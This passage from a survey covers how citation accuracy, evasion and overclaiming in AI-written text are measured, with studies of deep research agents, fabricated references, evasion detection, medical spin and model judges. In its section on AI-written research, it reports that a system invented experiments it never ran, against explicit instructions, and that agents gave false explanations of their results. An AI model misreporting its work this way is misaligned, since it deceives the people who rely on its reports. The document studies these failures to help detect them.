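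Engines with more precise citations tended to give answers that people found less helpful (a correlation of −0.96, though across only four engines). A plausible explanation is that copying from a page makes a citation accurate even when the page is irrelevant to the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution.

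Also in 2023, Tianyu Gao and colleagues released ALCE, a benchmark for text with citations. Its method checks the sentences of the finished text and their citations against the source documents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard way to measure recall.

Deep research agents cite far more pages than the early search engines did. Du and colleagues found citation accuracy of 90% for Perplexity's agent, 84% for Grok's, 81% for Gemini's and 78% for OpenAI's. Gemini's averaged 111 supported citations per task, compared with 31 for Perplexity's. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) later built on the same tasks, refining the prompts and adding checklists for grading the reports.

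Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models 130 queries drawn from those tasks and another benchmark. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific facts in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. These figures aren't comparable with Du and colleagues', because the models, the judges and the rules for pairing claims with citations all differ. The gap between relevance and factual support in Onweller and colleagues' results is more informative, because both were measured on the same citations. It suggests that a link to a page on the right topic is weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

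Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search. With a limit of two tool calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims. That fell to 46% with a limit of ten and 17% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80% with a limit of two to 58% with a limit of 150. The rates for working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers suggest that the models lose track of which source contained what. Longer searches may instead lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

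Hirsch and colleagues looked for the point at which errors enter. A deep research system usually consists of several agents, some of which search and take notes while another, the orchestrator, assembles the report. They checked each agent's sentences against what that agent had received, and sorted the errors into four types:

- a hallucination, which the agent's inputs don't support
- reliance on an input that had no citation itself
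- a supported sentence with no citation
- a supported sentence whose citations leave out a source it needs

In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the snippets taken from a single document had errors, compared with 62% of sentences in summaries of all the documents returned for a query. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, and about 31% of those were hallucinations, while the rest were citation mistakes. A low recall score can therefore mean that a system makes things up or loses track of good sources. Hirsch and colleagues raised recall by 5% by telling the orchestrator not to use uncited material and by giving it the original snippets instead of another agent's notes.

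### Sources that never existed

A dead link may point to a page that has since disappeared or to one that the model invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes these cases by checking for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. If there is no copy, the paper counts the address as invented.

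Across ten models and agents, 5% to 18% of cited web addresses didn't work and 3% to 13% were probably invented. Gemini's deep research agent had the highest rate, at 13.3% of 11,309 addresses. The rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%, and most of its dead links were to pages that had once existed. Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invention lower bounds, but they acknowledge that the archive is incomplete. A real page that disappeared before anyone archived it would count as invented, which pushes the estimate up.

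Reported rates are much higher in medicine. *Fabricated citations*, an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, cites earlier estimates that language models fabricate 30% to 69% of the references they generate in that field. Part of the difference may be that some medical studies test models without search. For example, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested without retrieval and describes the result as a baseline that doesn't reflect optimized use. The audit itself found that fabricated references had entered the peer-reviewed literature at an accelerating rate.

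A model can cite a real source that doesn't support its statement. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, a program that creates medical questions and checks whether the sources in a model's answers support its statements. According to the summary in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, answers with valid links weren't always fully supported, even when the model retrieved documents before answering.

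### Whether automated checkers agree with people

Most error rates since 2023 come from model judges, so they include the judges' mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues tested their method on 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two graduate students independently gave each sentence one of six labels, such as "hallucination" or "no issues", and a third settled any disagreements. The first two students' labels had a kappa of 0.71. The automated method matched the settled labels on 76% of sentences, with a slightly lower kappa of 0.62. But with 50 sentences, the margin of error on that 76% is about 12 points either way.

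*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the preprint of the SourceCheckup study, reports that GPT-4 agreed with doctors 88% of the time on medical sources. This figure is not corrected for chance. For comparison, pairs of crowd workers in Liu and colleagues' study agreed more than 82% of the time on each of their judgements.

Checkers vary widely in accuracy. *DeepFact* (2026) compares several on claims with known labels, counting contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. Its own checker, which searches for the technical details that decide whether a claim holds, was right 83.4% of the time. The best general research agent scored 69.1% and the best traditional fact-checking pipeline 58.5%. The research agents tended to accept sources as support when they were only on the right topic. Deeper searching by one agent raised the cost from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim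 without improving accuracy. The same team built the benchmark and the winning checker, so its lead might be smaller in an independent comparison.

A judge's mistakes can make good systems look worse than they are. Suppose a judge is wrong about 12% of good citations and 12% of bad ones. If 90% of a system's citations are good, the judge will pass 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12, or about 80%. If half of another system's citations are good, the errors cancel out and the judge will pass 50%. The ranking of the two systems is still right, but the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to about 30.

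### Credibility and truth in debate studies

Studies of debate often score something close to citation accuracy without fully checking citations against their sources. In American college debate, students prepare "evidence cards", which contain a quotation from a source, a citation and a short summary of the argument. Wu, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate*, compared 30 students' cards with cards that a GPT-4 model made from the same source texts. Their codebook rates credibility from 0 to 2. A source that is unreliable and can't be found from its citation gets 0, an identifiable source without peer review generally gets 1, and a peer-reviewed source gets 2. The students and the model scored about the same, as expected given that they used the same sources.

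This scale rates the source's credibility but not whether the source supports the claim. If Hartley's study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, the bus-lane passage would get full marks for credibility despite the false figure. The codebook penalizes inaccurate summaries under logical reasoning, so a grader who looked only at the credibility score would miss the error.

*InspireDebate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures whether debaters' factual claims are true. A language model breaks each debater's speeches into separate factual claims and checks them with a web search. The score, called fact authenticity, is the share of claims across all rounds that are verified as true. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.47. The Llama model reached 0.73 after training on debate examples and on the team's own scores, with web search available during the debates.

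Of the system's six dimensions, fact authenticity had the weakest correlation with human judgement, at 0.23. The search-based checker may often be wrong, or the human raters may have noticed style more readily than false facts. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### What the check misses

A judge that never opens the source can only grade how a citation looks, but invented references are often correctly formatted, name real researchers and have plausible dates. They can even raise a judge's score. Du and colleagues remove citation formatting from a report before one judge scores its quality, because elaborate citation styles can distort that score. A different judge compares the report's claims with the cited pages.

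Some sources can't be opened. Onweller and colleagues count a page that blocks their program as a failed link, while Rao and colleagues leave such pages out. In one of their tests, websites refused access to between 6.6% and 17.0% of addresses, depending on the model, and most of these belonged to academic publishers. An audit with a real browser found that 99.7% of the refused pages were live, so counting them as failures would penalize writers for citing journals. But if they are left out, an unsupported claim can go undetected because its source is paywalled. In the bus-lane report, leaving out the paywalled citation raises precision from 5/8 (62.5%) to 5/7 (71%), even though the claim about the lane's cost is still unchecked.

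A true claim can also have the wrong citation. The shops on Mill Road may have lost no trade, but an article about parking fines doesn't support that. The claim fails the citation check but could pass a truth check like Wang and colleagues'. The reverse happens when a writer faithfully reports a mistaken source. Liu and colleagues stress that they measure whether readers can verify a statement, not whether it is true.

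The check also does not assess whether a source is good enough for the reader's purpose. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats this as a separate question, which depends on the study's design, its age, the people it covered and the institution behind it.

Accurate citations can also be one-sided. Suppose eight studies have timed traffic on roads with new bus lanes, and five found no improvement. A writer who describes only the other three, correctly and with proper citations, gets 100% for both precision and recall, because both measures cover only the claims and sources in the text. A grader would have to search for the missing studies to catch the omission, then decide which ones a fair writer would have mentioned, and experts may disagree about that on a contested topic.

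## How evasion and overclaiming are measured

Evasion and overclaiming are harder to check than a citation, which a grader can check by opening the source. The grader has to work out what the writer should have answered, or how strong a claim the evidence supports, and neither may be written down.

Evasion and overclaiming are both errors of commitment, meaning what a writer is prepared to stand behind. A writer who evades commits to less than the question requires, and one who overclaims commits to more than the evidence supports. The bus-lane passage does both, since it takes no position on the lost parking but a very strong one on travel for everyone. A judge needs the question to detect the evasion and the evidence to detect the overclaiming.

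### Evasion in political interviews

Political interviews are a good place to study evasion because the questions are on the record. Peter Bull's 2003 research found that politicians reply explicitly to only 39% to 46% of questions in televised interviews, compared with 70% to 89% for other people. Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues cite those figures in *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes CLARITY, a contest to build systems that detect evasive answers. The contest uses a taxonomy the group first published in 2024, with three levels of clarity and nine more specific labels. Each label belongs to exactly one level, according to one team's report, *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026).

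The answers below are invented replies to the question "How many parking spaces will the Station Road bus lane remove?"

| Clarity | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "Forty." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "Every space between the bridge and the church." |
| Ambivalent | General | "Some parking will have to go." |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "Twelve on the north side." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Station Road is one of the finest streets in the country." |
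| Ambivalent | Deflection | "Parking matters, but what people ask me about is late buses." |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I won't discuss numbers before the council votes." |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "I don't know." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Do you mean during the works or afterwards?" |

These categories don't rank replies from good to bad. A clear non-reply such as "I don't know" may be honest, and nobody would mistake it for an answer. Evasion, in the sense of appearing to respond without answering, falls under "ambivalent", mostly as dodging or deflection. The bus-lane writer's tribute to the shopkeepers is a deflection because it starts with their objection and then moves to something else.

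The training data consists of 3,445 question-and-answer pairs from 287 interviews with four American presidents. Interviewers often ask several things at once, so the researchers had ChatGPT split each exchange into single questions with the matching parts of the answer. Three annotators checked the splits against the full interview and labeled each pair. To check that the annotators were reading the full text, the researchers planted 31 pairs whose extracted version suggested the wrong label. The annotators still labeled them correctly.

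All three annotators labeled the same 317 pairs. Their agreement, measured with Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.64 for the three clarity levels and 0.48 for the nine labels. They almost never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply (0.97), but they had trouble telling a general answer from an implicit one (0.43). For example, one listener can hear "Some parking will have to go" as a vague answer, while another hears a politician admitting that the number is large.

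### How well systems detect it

Thomas and colleagues scored the contest on 237 new pairs by macro-F1, the average of each label's F1 score, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. The best system, from the team TeleAI, reached 0.89 on the clarity levels and 0.68 on the nine labels. The second-best score on the nine labels was 0.61, and the median was about 0.52.

The scoring was lenient, because a prediction counted as correct if it matched either annotator's label. The training data had only one evasion label per pair, as *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) explains, so the systems learned from one person's reading of each pair. The nine labels remain hard even under lenient scoring. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the task also scored 0.68 on them, but the organizers took that figure from their earlier work, apparently on other interviews, so the tie with TeleAI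 doesn't mean much.

TeleAI had its model predict one of the nine labels and then looked up the matching clarity level, rather than asking the model directly how clear an answer was. Four of the top seven teams on clarity did the same. Thomas and colleagues conclude that models reason better about specific kinds of evasion than about clarity in general. A simpler advantage is that many labelling mistakes don't change the clarity level. For example, a system that confuses dodging with deflection still rates the answer "ambivalent".

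Another team, AsymVerify, had GPT-5.2 classify each answer and then recheck the classifications it was less confident about. It checked answers it had called clear for hidden ambiguity, and answers it had called ambivalent for a direct answer. The system scored 0.85 on clarity. Smaller models trained on the labels did worse, scoring at most 0.81 on clarity and 0.50 on the nine labels.

All of this comes from transcripts of American presidents, which leave out tone of voice and gesture. *PolERo* (2026) argues that institutions and interview formats shape how people evade, and adds 3,574 human-annotated examples from Romanian politics for comparison. The labels also describe only what a speaker did, not whether she meant to mislead anyone or owed the interviewer an answer, so a mayor who won't discuss an ongoing court case gets the same label as one who won't discuss her expenses.

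### Critical questions

An essay has no interviewer, so someone has to decide which questions it should answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) derives these questions from the form of the argument. It uses the argumentation schemes catalogued by Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno. A scheme is a common pattern of reasoning, such as arguing from consequences or from an analogy, and it comes with critical questions that can defeat an argument of that kind.

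In the bus-lane passage, the writer argues from an example, using Mill Road to support a claim about every main road. One critical question for that scheme is whether the example is typical, so she needs to address whether Mill Road resembles the other roads, even if no shopkeeper raises the question. If she had argued from a traffic engineer's opinion instead, she would need to address the engineer's expertise and whether other engineers agree.

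Henselmans and colleagues apply this to language models' answers to moral dilemmas, in four phases:

1. The model reads a dilemma and gives a verdict. The researchers separate the reasoning it produced before the verdict from the justification it gave with it.
2. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifies the main scheme in the text. It chooses from 13 schemes that the researchers considered relevant to moral argument, or from about 45 others if none of those fits. It then rewords the scheme's critical questions to mention the people and stakes in the dilemma.
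3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the answers independently.

Phases 2 to 4 run once on the reasoning and once on the justification. The 200 dilemmas come from the ambiguous part of the MoralChoice benchmark, where no action is clearly preferable, so there is no answer key. A utilitarian and a believer in absolute duties can both score well if they can defend what they said.

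The judges score seven dimensions as not met, partially met or fully met, which become 0, 0.5 and 1. Three of them are local and apply to each answer separately. These are Govier's conditions: acceptability, relevance and grounds. The other four are global and apply to the defense as a whole:

- Global acceptability is whether the defense describes the dilemma and the earlier arguments faithfully.
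- Global relevance is whether its sub-arguments bear on the premises they are supposed to support or counter.
- Global sufficiency is whether it deals adequately with the critical questions.
- Commitment stability is whether the model holds the same position throughout.

Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts per dilemma and two judges make 7,200 possible sets of scores, which the researchers call cells. They lost 400 because OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning and 22 more because of refusals and technical errors, leaving 6,778.

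### How far the two judges agreed

A defense failed if it got the lowest score on at least one dimension. The judges agreed on whether a defense had failed in 89.6% of cases. People reviewed the 352 disagreements and decided which scoring was right.

Only 18.2% of cells were failures, so the judges would agree about 70% of the time by chance, and kappa is roughly 0.65. Most of the agreement also comes from models that rarely fail. The judges never disagreed about Qwen 3.6 Plus, which failed in 3.3% of cells. They disagreed most often about Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, the two models with the most failures, with different verdicts on about 30% of their defenses.

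| Model | Average score | Commitment stability | Cells with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 0.91 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 0.91 | 4.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.91 | 10.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 11.3% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 54.8% |

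Claude and DeepSeek have the same average score, although Claude fails more than twelve times as often. Nearly every model gets almost full marks for relevance, which raises the averages.

Llama's high failure rate partly reflects parsing errors, because the model often didn't follow the required output format. Claude also had a high failure rate when judging its own defenses, but GPT-5.4 failed those defenses on global sufficiency at essentially the same rate, so self-judging is unlikely to explain the result.

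### Hedging, not length

The failures were concentrated on two dimensions, global sufficiency and local grounds. Claude failed global sufficiency in 51.1% of cells and local grounds in 22.5%. Llama failed local grounds in 46.9% and global sufficiency in 29.8%. Every model failed relevance in less than 0.5% of cells. The models' arguments stay on the subject and are mostly believable, but they don't always give a good enough reason.

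One might suspect that the weak defenses are just shorter. But those with low scores for grounds had a median of 738 words, against 767 for those with high scores. They differed much more in how the models hedged. Henselmans and colleagues counted four kinds of qualifying words and compared the low-scoring defenses with the rest:

| Kind of qualifier | Low grounds | Other defenses |
|---|---|---|
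| Modal words ("might", "perhaps", "could") | 13.4 per 1,000 words | 8.8 per 1,000 words |
| First-person doubt ("I think", "unclear") | in 27.1% of defenses | in 18.7% of defenses |
| Contrast ("however", "although") | 2.4 per 1,000 words | 2.2 per 1,000 words |
| Frequency and scope ("sometimes", "in some cases") | 2.1 per 1,000 words | 2.1 per 1,000 words |

The last row matters for overclaiming because writers use words like "sometimes" and "in some cases" to keep a claim within its evidence. These words made no difference to the score for grounds. Contrasting words were more common in defenses that did well on global sufficiency, probably because a model that addresses a counterargument tends to write "however".

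These correlations could arise in several ways. Hedging may weaken the defense, a model may hedge because its argument is already weak, or the judges may mark down hedged wording however strong the argument is. The count is also crude because it includes "may" in the sense of permission and "could" in the sense of ability.

The study also compared the two texts that each model defended, its reasoning and its justification. Reasoning scored slightly higher on every dimension, by 0.002 to 0.037 points. This may be because models were given both texts when defending their reasoning, but only the justification when defending that. On at least a fifth of the dilemmas, a model's justification used a different scheme from its reasoning. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8% of the reasoning texts to about 16% of the justifications. A reader who sees only the justification may therefore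 ask critical questions about an argument the model hadn't relied on.

### Why commitment stability isn't in the total

Henselmans and colleagues report commitment stability separately and leave it out of both the average and the failure rate. They follow Walton, who holds that changing one's position in response to a new consideration is a proper part of ethical argument. He and Erik Krabbe write that a dialogue becomes pointless if a participant keeps hedging to avoid being held to a position, or never concedes however good the objection. If stability earned points, a model could gain them by keeping its position no matter what the questions raised.

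Commitment stability is left out of the total, but it correlates with two dimensions that count, global sufficiency (a rank correlation of 0.49) and, less closely, local grounds (0.27). A model that narrows its claim under questioning is therefore likely to lose points anyway. Some of this correlation may be a halo effect, because the same judge scores all seven dimensions together.

When a defense was unstable, the model had usually kept its position but weakened it. Only 2.1% of cells (144) got the lowest stability score, which is given for contradicting or abandoning the original argument, and all of them also failed on global sufficiency.

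Weakening a claim can be the honest thing to do. Suppose someone asks the bus-lane writer whether Mill Road is typical. She could reply, "No, it's wider than most, so I'd limit the proposal to roads with room for a separate lane," or "It may be typical in some respects, though I think the picture could be unclear elsewhere." Both replies commit her to less than "every main road", but readers can learn what she still claims and why she gave up the rest only from the first.

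Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric can't distinguish evasion from principled concession, because it only measures whether a claim has become narrower, not whether it should have. They still describe what they observed as evasion of commitment rather than principled concession, which goes further than their data allows. They searched the defenses for phrases such as "you're right" and "on reflection", but 96.7% contained none, and the rest were inconclusive. A model can also concede a point without using any of those phrases.

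They propose testing models in situations where the people affected by a decision are present and can accept or reject a concession. An easier test would be to have the judge write down the model's claim before and after the questions, and identify which question justified the change. The second reply about Mill Road would fail, because nobody could write down what it claims. As far as the study shows, nobody has tried this test.

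### Strength, scope and certainty

Most work on overclaiming is about scientific writing, where the evidence is usually in the same document or in a linked source. A claim can go beyond its evidence in three ways.

One kind of overclaiming concerns strength, as when a writer reports a cause where the study found only an association. If Hartley had no comparison road, she could report that journeys were shorter after the lane opened, but "the lane made journeys shorter" would be too strong, because roadworks nearby might have ended in the same month. Another kind concerns scope, or saying "all" when the evidence covers "some", as the bus-lane passage does with "everyone". The last concerns certainty, and "plainly" is an example.

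A sentence can get one of these wrong and the others right. "Bus lanes might be associated with shorter journeys in every city in the world" is modest in strength and certainty, but its scope is very broad.

*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) measures four kinds of distortion separately. It uses 800 pairs, each matching a finding from a paper in medicine, psychology, biology or computer science with a version from a news story or tweet. Crowd workers rated how certain each version sounds, identified what causal relation it describes, and marked whether one makes a more general claim than the other. They also rated sensationalism, or urgent or exaggerated language meant to stir emotion. Because the workers looked at both versions, a researcher can tell which property changed between the paper and the report.

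### Spin in medical abstracts

Medicine has studied this problem for longer than most fields, under the name of spin, which means reporting a study's results in a distorted way, usually to the advantage of its authors. Researchers have checked the abstracts of randomized trials that didn't confirm their hypothesis, and found spin in 47% to 71% of them, depending on the field, according to Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*. They describe three groups of spin:

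- Misleading reporting includes leaving out an outcome that disappointed or promoting one that did well.
- Inappropriate interpretation includes causal language that the results don't justify.
- Inappropriate extrapolation applies the results to people the trial didn't cover.

Interpretation and extrapolation correspond to strength and scope. Misleading reporting corresponds to neither, because each sentence in the abstract may be accurate and properly qualified. The fault is in what the authors chose to report, and a judge can find it only by comparing the abstract with the trial's original plan.

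Ajdovec and colleagues tested whether small open models could do one part of that comparison, deciding whether a reported outcome matches the planned one. If a trial was meant to measure pain severity and the range of motion of the knee, and the paper reports only pain, the outcomes don't match. The researchers used 300 pairs to adjust the method and 2,496 to test it. A majority vote of three models reached an F1 of 0.78 at recognizing matches and an accuracy of 90%. But 79% of the pairs don't match, so a program that always answered "no match" would be 79% accurate. Older language models trained specifically on such pairs had reached an F1 of 0.87 to 0.90, although on data that included duplicates.

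The models had tended to accept an outcome that the paper reported only in part, so the researchers told them to require every component. This raised F1 for two of the four models. But warning a judge about one kind of error can easily lead it to make more of the opposite kind. Llama 3 applied the instruction so strictly that it recognized only 33% of the true matches, down from 58%.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) tested 22 language models on spin in abstracts, including whether they could detect it. It includes abstracts that researchers had rewritten without the spin, so a judge can compare two accounts of the same trial that differ in presentation.

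### Comparing a summary with its original

Language models also introduce overclaims of their own. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, had ten models summarize 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals, for a total of 4,900 summaries. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

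- A statement about particular patients becomes one about a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- A past-tense result becomes a present-tense fact.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

In one case, the original said that two specific weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients.

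Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, 89 of LLaMA 3.3's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The researchers also compared the models' summaries of 100 full articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for doctors. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion as the experts' summaries, which didn't differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

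Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. DeepSeek went from 46 broad summaries in 100 to 87, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why the instruction backfired. A lower temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

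The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The measure also has two weaknesses that would apply to any model. It counts a change from "coffee did not cause extra heartbeats" to "coffee does not cause extra heartbeats" as an overclaim, though many readers wouldn't. It also compares the summary with the original text, not with the data behind it. More than half of the 200 abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, and a model that copied one would pass even if the data didn't support it.

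### Scoring a claim against its own evidence

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compare claims directly with the evidence, using a graded scale. They reason that claims in research papers are rarely false outright. More often, the claims are somewhat stronger than the results justify, and a yes-or-no label can't show by how much.

Researchers collected 872 machine-learning papers with public peer reviews and used eight language models to annotate them. The models picked out 10,641 claims from abstracts and introductions, then searched the rest of each paper for sentences, tables and figures relevant to each claim. Each model then scored the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), once from the paper alone and once more for each peer review, with that review added.

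Applied to Hartley's study, still without a comparison road, such a scale might work like this. The scores are illustrative.

| Claim | What goes beyond the evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Morning-peak buses on Mill Road took 13 per cent less time after the lane opened. | Nothing | 0 |
| The lane cut bus journey times on Mill Road. | The causal verb, and the rest of the day | 0.4 |
| Bus lanes cut bus journey times. | The same, and every other road | 0.7 |
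| Bus lanes plainly make travel faster for everyone. | The same, and drivers, pedestrians and the certainty | 1 |

Reading a peer review raised the scores by only 0.028 on average. About half went up and a third went down. The reviews also brought the eight models' scores closer together, which suggests that a reviewer's criticism gives the models something specific to agree on.

To check the scores, two evaluators with doctoral-level training rated 30 claims on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha between the models' scores and the human ratings was 0.62. That is better than most of the figures for the broad dimensions of argument quality, but 30 claims is a small sample for a dataset of over 10,000. James and colleagues also kept only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score. This makes the reviews more consistent but may exclude papers on which experts disagree about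 how much the evidence shows.

Another way to use the comparison is to rewrite the claim until it no longer goes beyond the evidence. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) does this with the claim that a system called The AI Scientist "autonomously performs scientific discovery". The evidence shows that the system can produce ideas, code, experiments and manuscripts in machine learning, and that its papers have met a workshop's standard under restricted conditions. The revised claim is that it automates much of the work of producing such papers in those settings. This claim is still strong, but it no longer relies on a workshop acceptance as evidence of general scientific ability. The author can also compare the two versions to see what evidence she would need to make the original claim.

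### AI-written research

Systems like that one overclaim in their own papers. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) documents the failures of a system that extends existing machine-learning papers. Some of the papers it wrote reported findings that weren't evident from their own figures. Others described extra experiments that the system had never run, even though its instructions explicitly prohibited this. The invented experiments often appeared in secondary analyses, where a reviewer is less likely to look.

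A check like that of James and colleagues would miss an invented experiment. A judge that treats the body of the paper as evidence would see a claim as supported if the body described an experiment that supported it. To detect the invention, the judge would need the logs of what the system had run.

*Position* (2026) reports that three of five AI agents working on an open-ended task in a physics simulation defended their chosen solution with an incorrect physical explanation. A grader who checked only whether the result was good would have missed this. Five agents are too few to estimate a rate, but the case shows that a claim about why something works needs its own evidence. The paper proposes scoring "epistemic honesty" as a separate axis, based on whether a system states its uncertainty, mentions limitations and revises its beliefs when the data contradicts them.

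### One conclusion in three versions

Evasion and overclaiming pull in opposite directions, so a judge that penalizes only one of them encourages the other. Suppose someone asks whether the city should build more bus lanes, and Hartley's study is the only evidence. Here are three possible answers:

- **Hedged:** "Bus lanes may possibly shorten journeys in some places, and the city could perhaps consider whether further lanes might help."
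- **Measured:** "Buses on Mill Road took 13 per cent less time in the morning peak after the lane opened. That is a reason to try a lane on Station Road for six months, and to time the cars as well."
- **Bold:** "Yes. Bus lanes plainly make travel faster for everyone, and the city should put one on every main road."

The table scores each answer from 0 (no fault) to 1 (serious fault) on both axes. The last three columns show the score a judge would give if it subtracted the penalty from 1.

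| Version | Overclaiming | Evasion | Score if only overclaiming counts | Score if only evasion counts | Score if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Measured | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bold | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The measured answer overclaims slightly because it assumes that Station Road is enough like Mill Road to be worth a trial, and it evades slightly because it doesn't mention the other main roads. It scores below the hedged answer if the scoring penalizes only overclaiming, because the hedged answer claims almost nothing and so can't be wrong. It scores below the bold answer if the scoring penalizes only evasion. It scores highest as long as each axis carries more than a tenth of the weight.

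Counting hedging words is a poor way to score evasion. The hedged answer has five of the modal words on Henselmans and colleagues' list, and the other two have none. The measured answer limits its claim by naming a road, a time of day and a trial period, so a judge that penalized those modal words would give it the same score as the bold answer.

The scores also depend on the evidence. If Hartley had timed buses and cars on forty roads with new lanes and forty similar roads without them, and found shorter journeys on nearly all the roads with lanes, the bold answer would need only light editing and the measured one would understate the effect.

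## How closely model judges match human raters on each axis

The hedged, measured and bold answers about bus lanes are easy to tell apart because they were written as illustrations. Real arguments are less clear-cut, so anyone who uses a model judge on them needs evidence that it scores each axis roughly as people would. Researchers get this evidence by having models and people rate the same texts. The results depend on which people and texts they choose and how they calculate agreement.

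### An early test on fifteen dimensions

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 rate the 320 debate posts that Wachsmuth's three experts had scored. Each prompt covered one of the 15 dimensions, and the team ran every prompt at least three times. They also recruited 108 students to rate ten posts each, using simplified definitions.

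The models were much more consistent than the people. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40 among the experts and 0.37 among the students, but between 0.73 and 0.99 among repeated runs of the same model. The comparison favors the models, because three runs of one model aren't three independent opinions. PaLM 2's alpha of 0.99 mostly means that it gave the same answers each time it was run.

To compare models with people, the team kept only posts that all three raters in a group had scored the same. For the experts, that left between 53 posts (on appropriateness) and 136 (on global sufficiency). The highest alpha between models and people was 0.71, for PaLM 2 on appropriateness and global relevance. Unanimous posts are probably the clear cases, so agreement on the full set would likely be lower.

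GPT-3.5 disagreed systematically with the experts on local and global sufficiency, meaning its scores differed from theirs by more than random scoring would produce. Overclaiming and evasion should lower an argument's scores on these two dimensions. PaLM 2 agreed more closely with the experts but disagreed systematically with the students on global sufficiency.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also recommend models as extra raters, because adding five PaLM 2 ratings to the experts' raised agreement (alpha) from 0.40 to 0.50. But PaLM 2 nearly always gives the same rating when asked again, so its five ratings would have agreed with one another whether or not they were right. Adding just one rating lowered alpha to 0.37, and that drop is a better guide to whether PaLM 2 rated like an expert.

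### Comparing arguments in pairs

Both of those models are long out of date. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 newer open-weight models on the Webis-ArgQuality-20 corpus, although none is among the strongest models of 2026. The models compared two arguments on the same topic for logical, rhetorical or dialectical quality and answered "A", "B" or "Tie". Each dimension had 13,952 pairs, so each of the 1,271 arguments appeared in about 22 of them. The human labels came from crowd workers, one per pair.

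The researchers turned these comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each argument a strength γ and sets the probability that argument i beats argument j at γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). An argument with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable.

Llama-70B came closest to the human ranking when its prompt included three example comparisons. Averaged over the dimensions, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.473 with the human scores and a Kendall correlation of 0.327, which means the two rankings put about 66% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for a random ranking.

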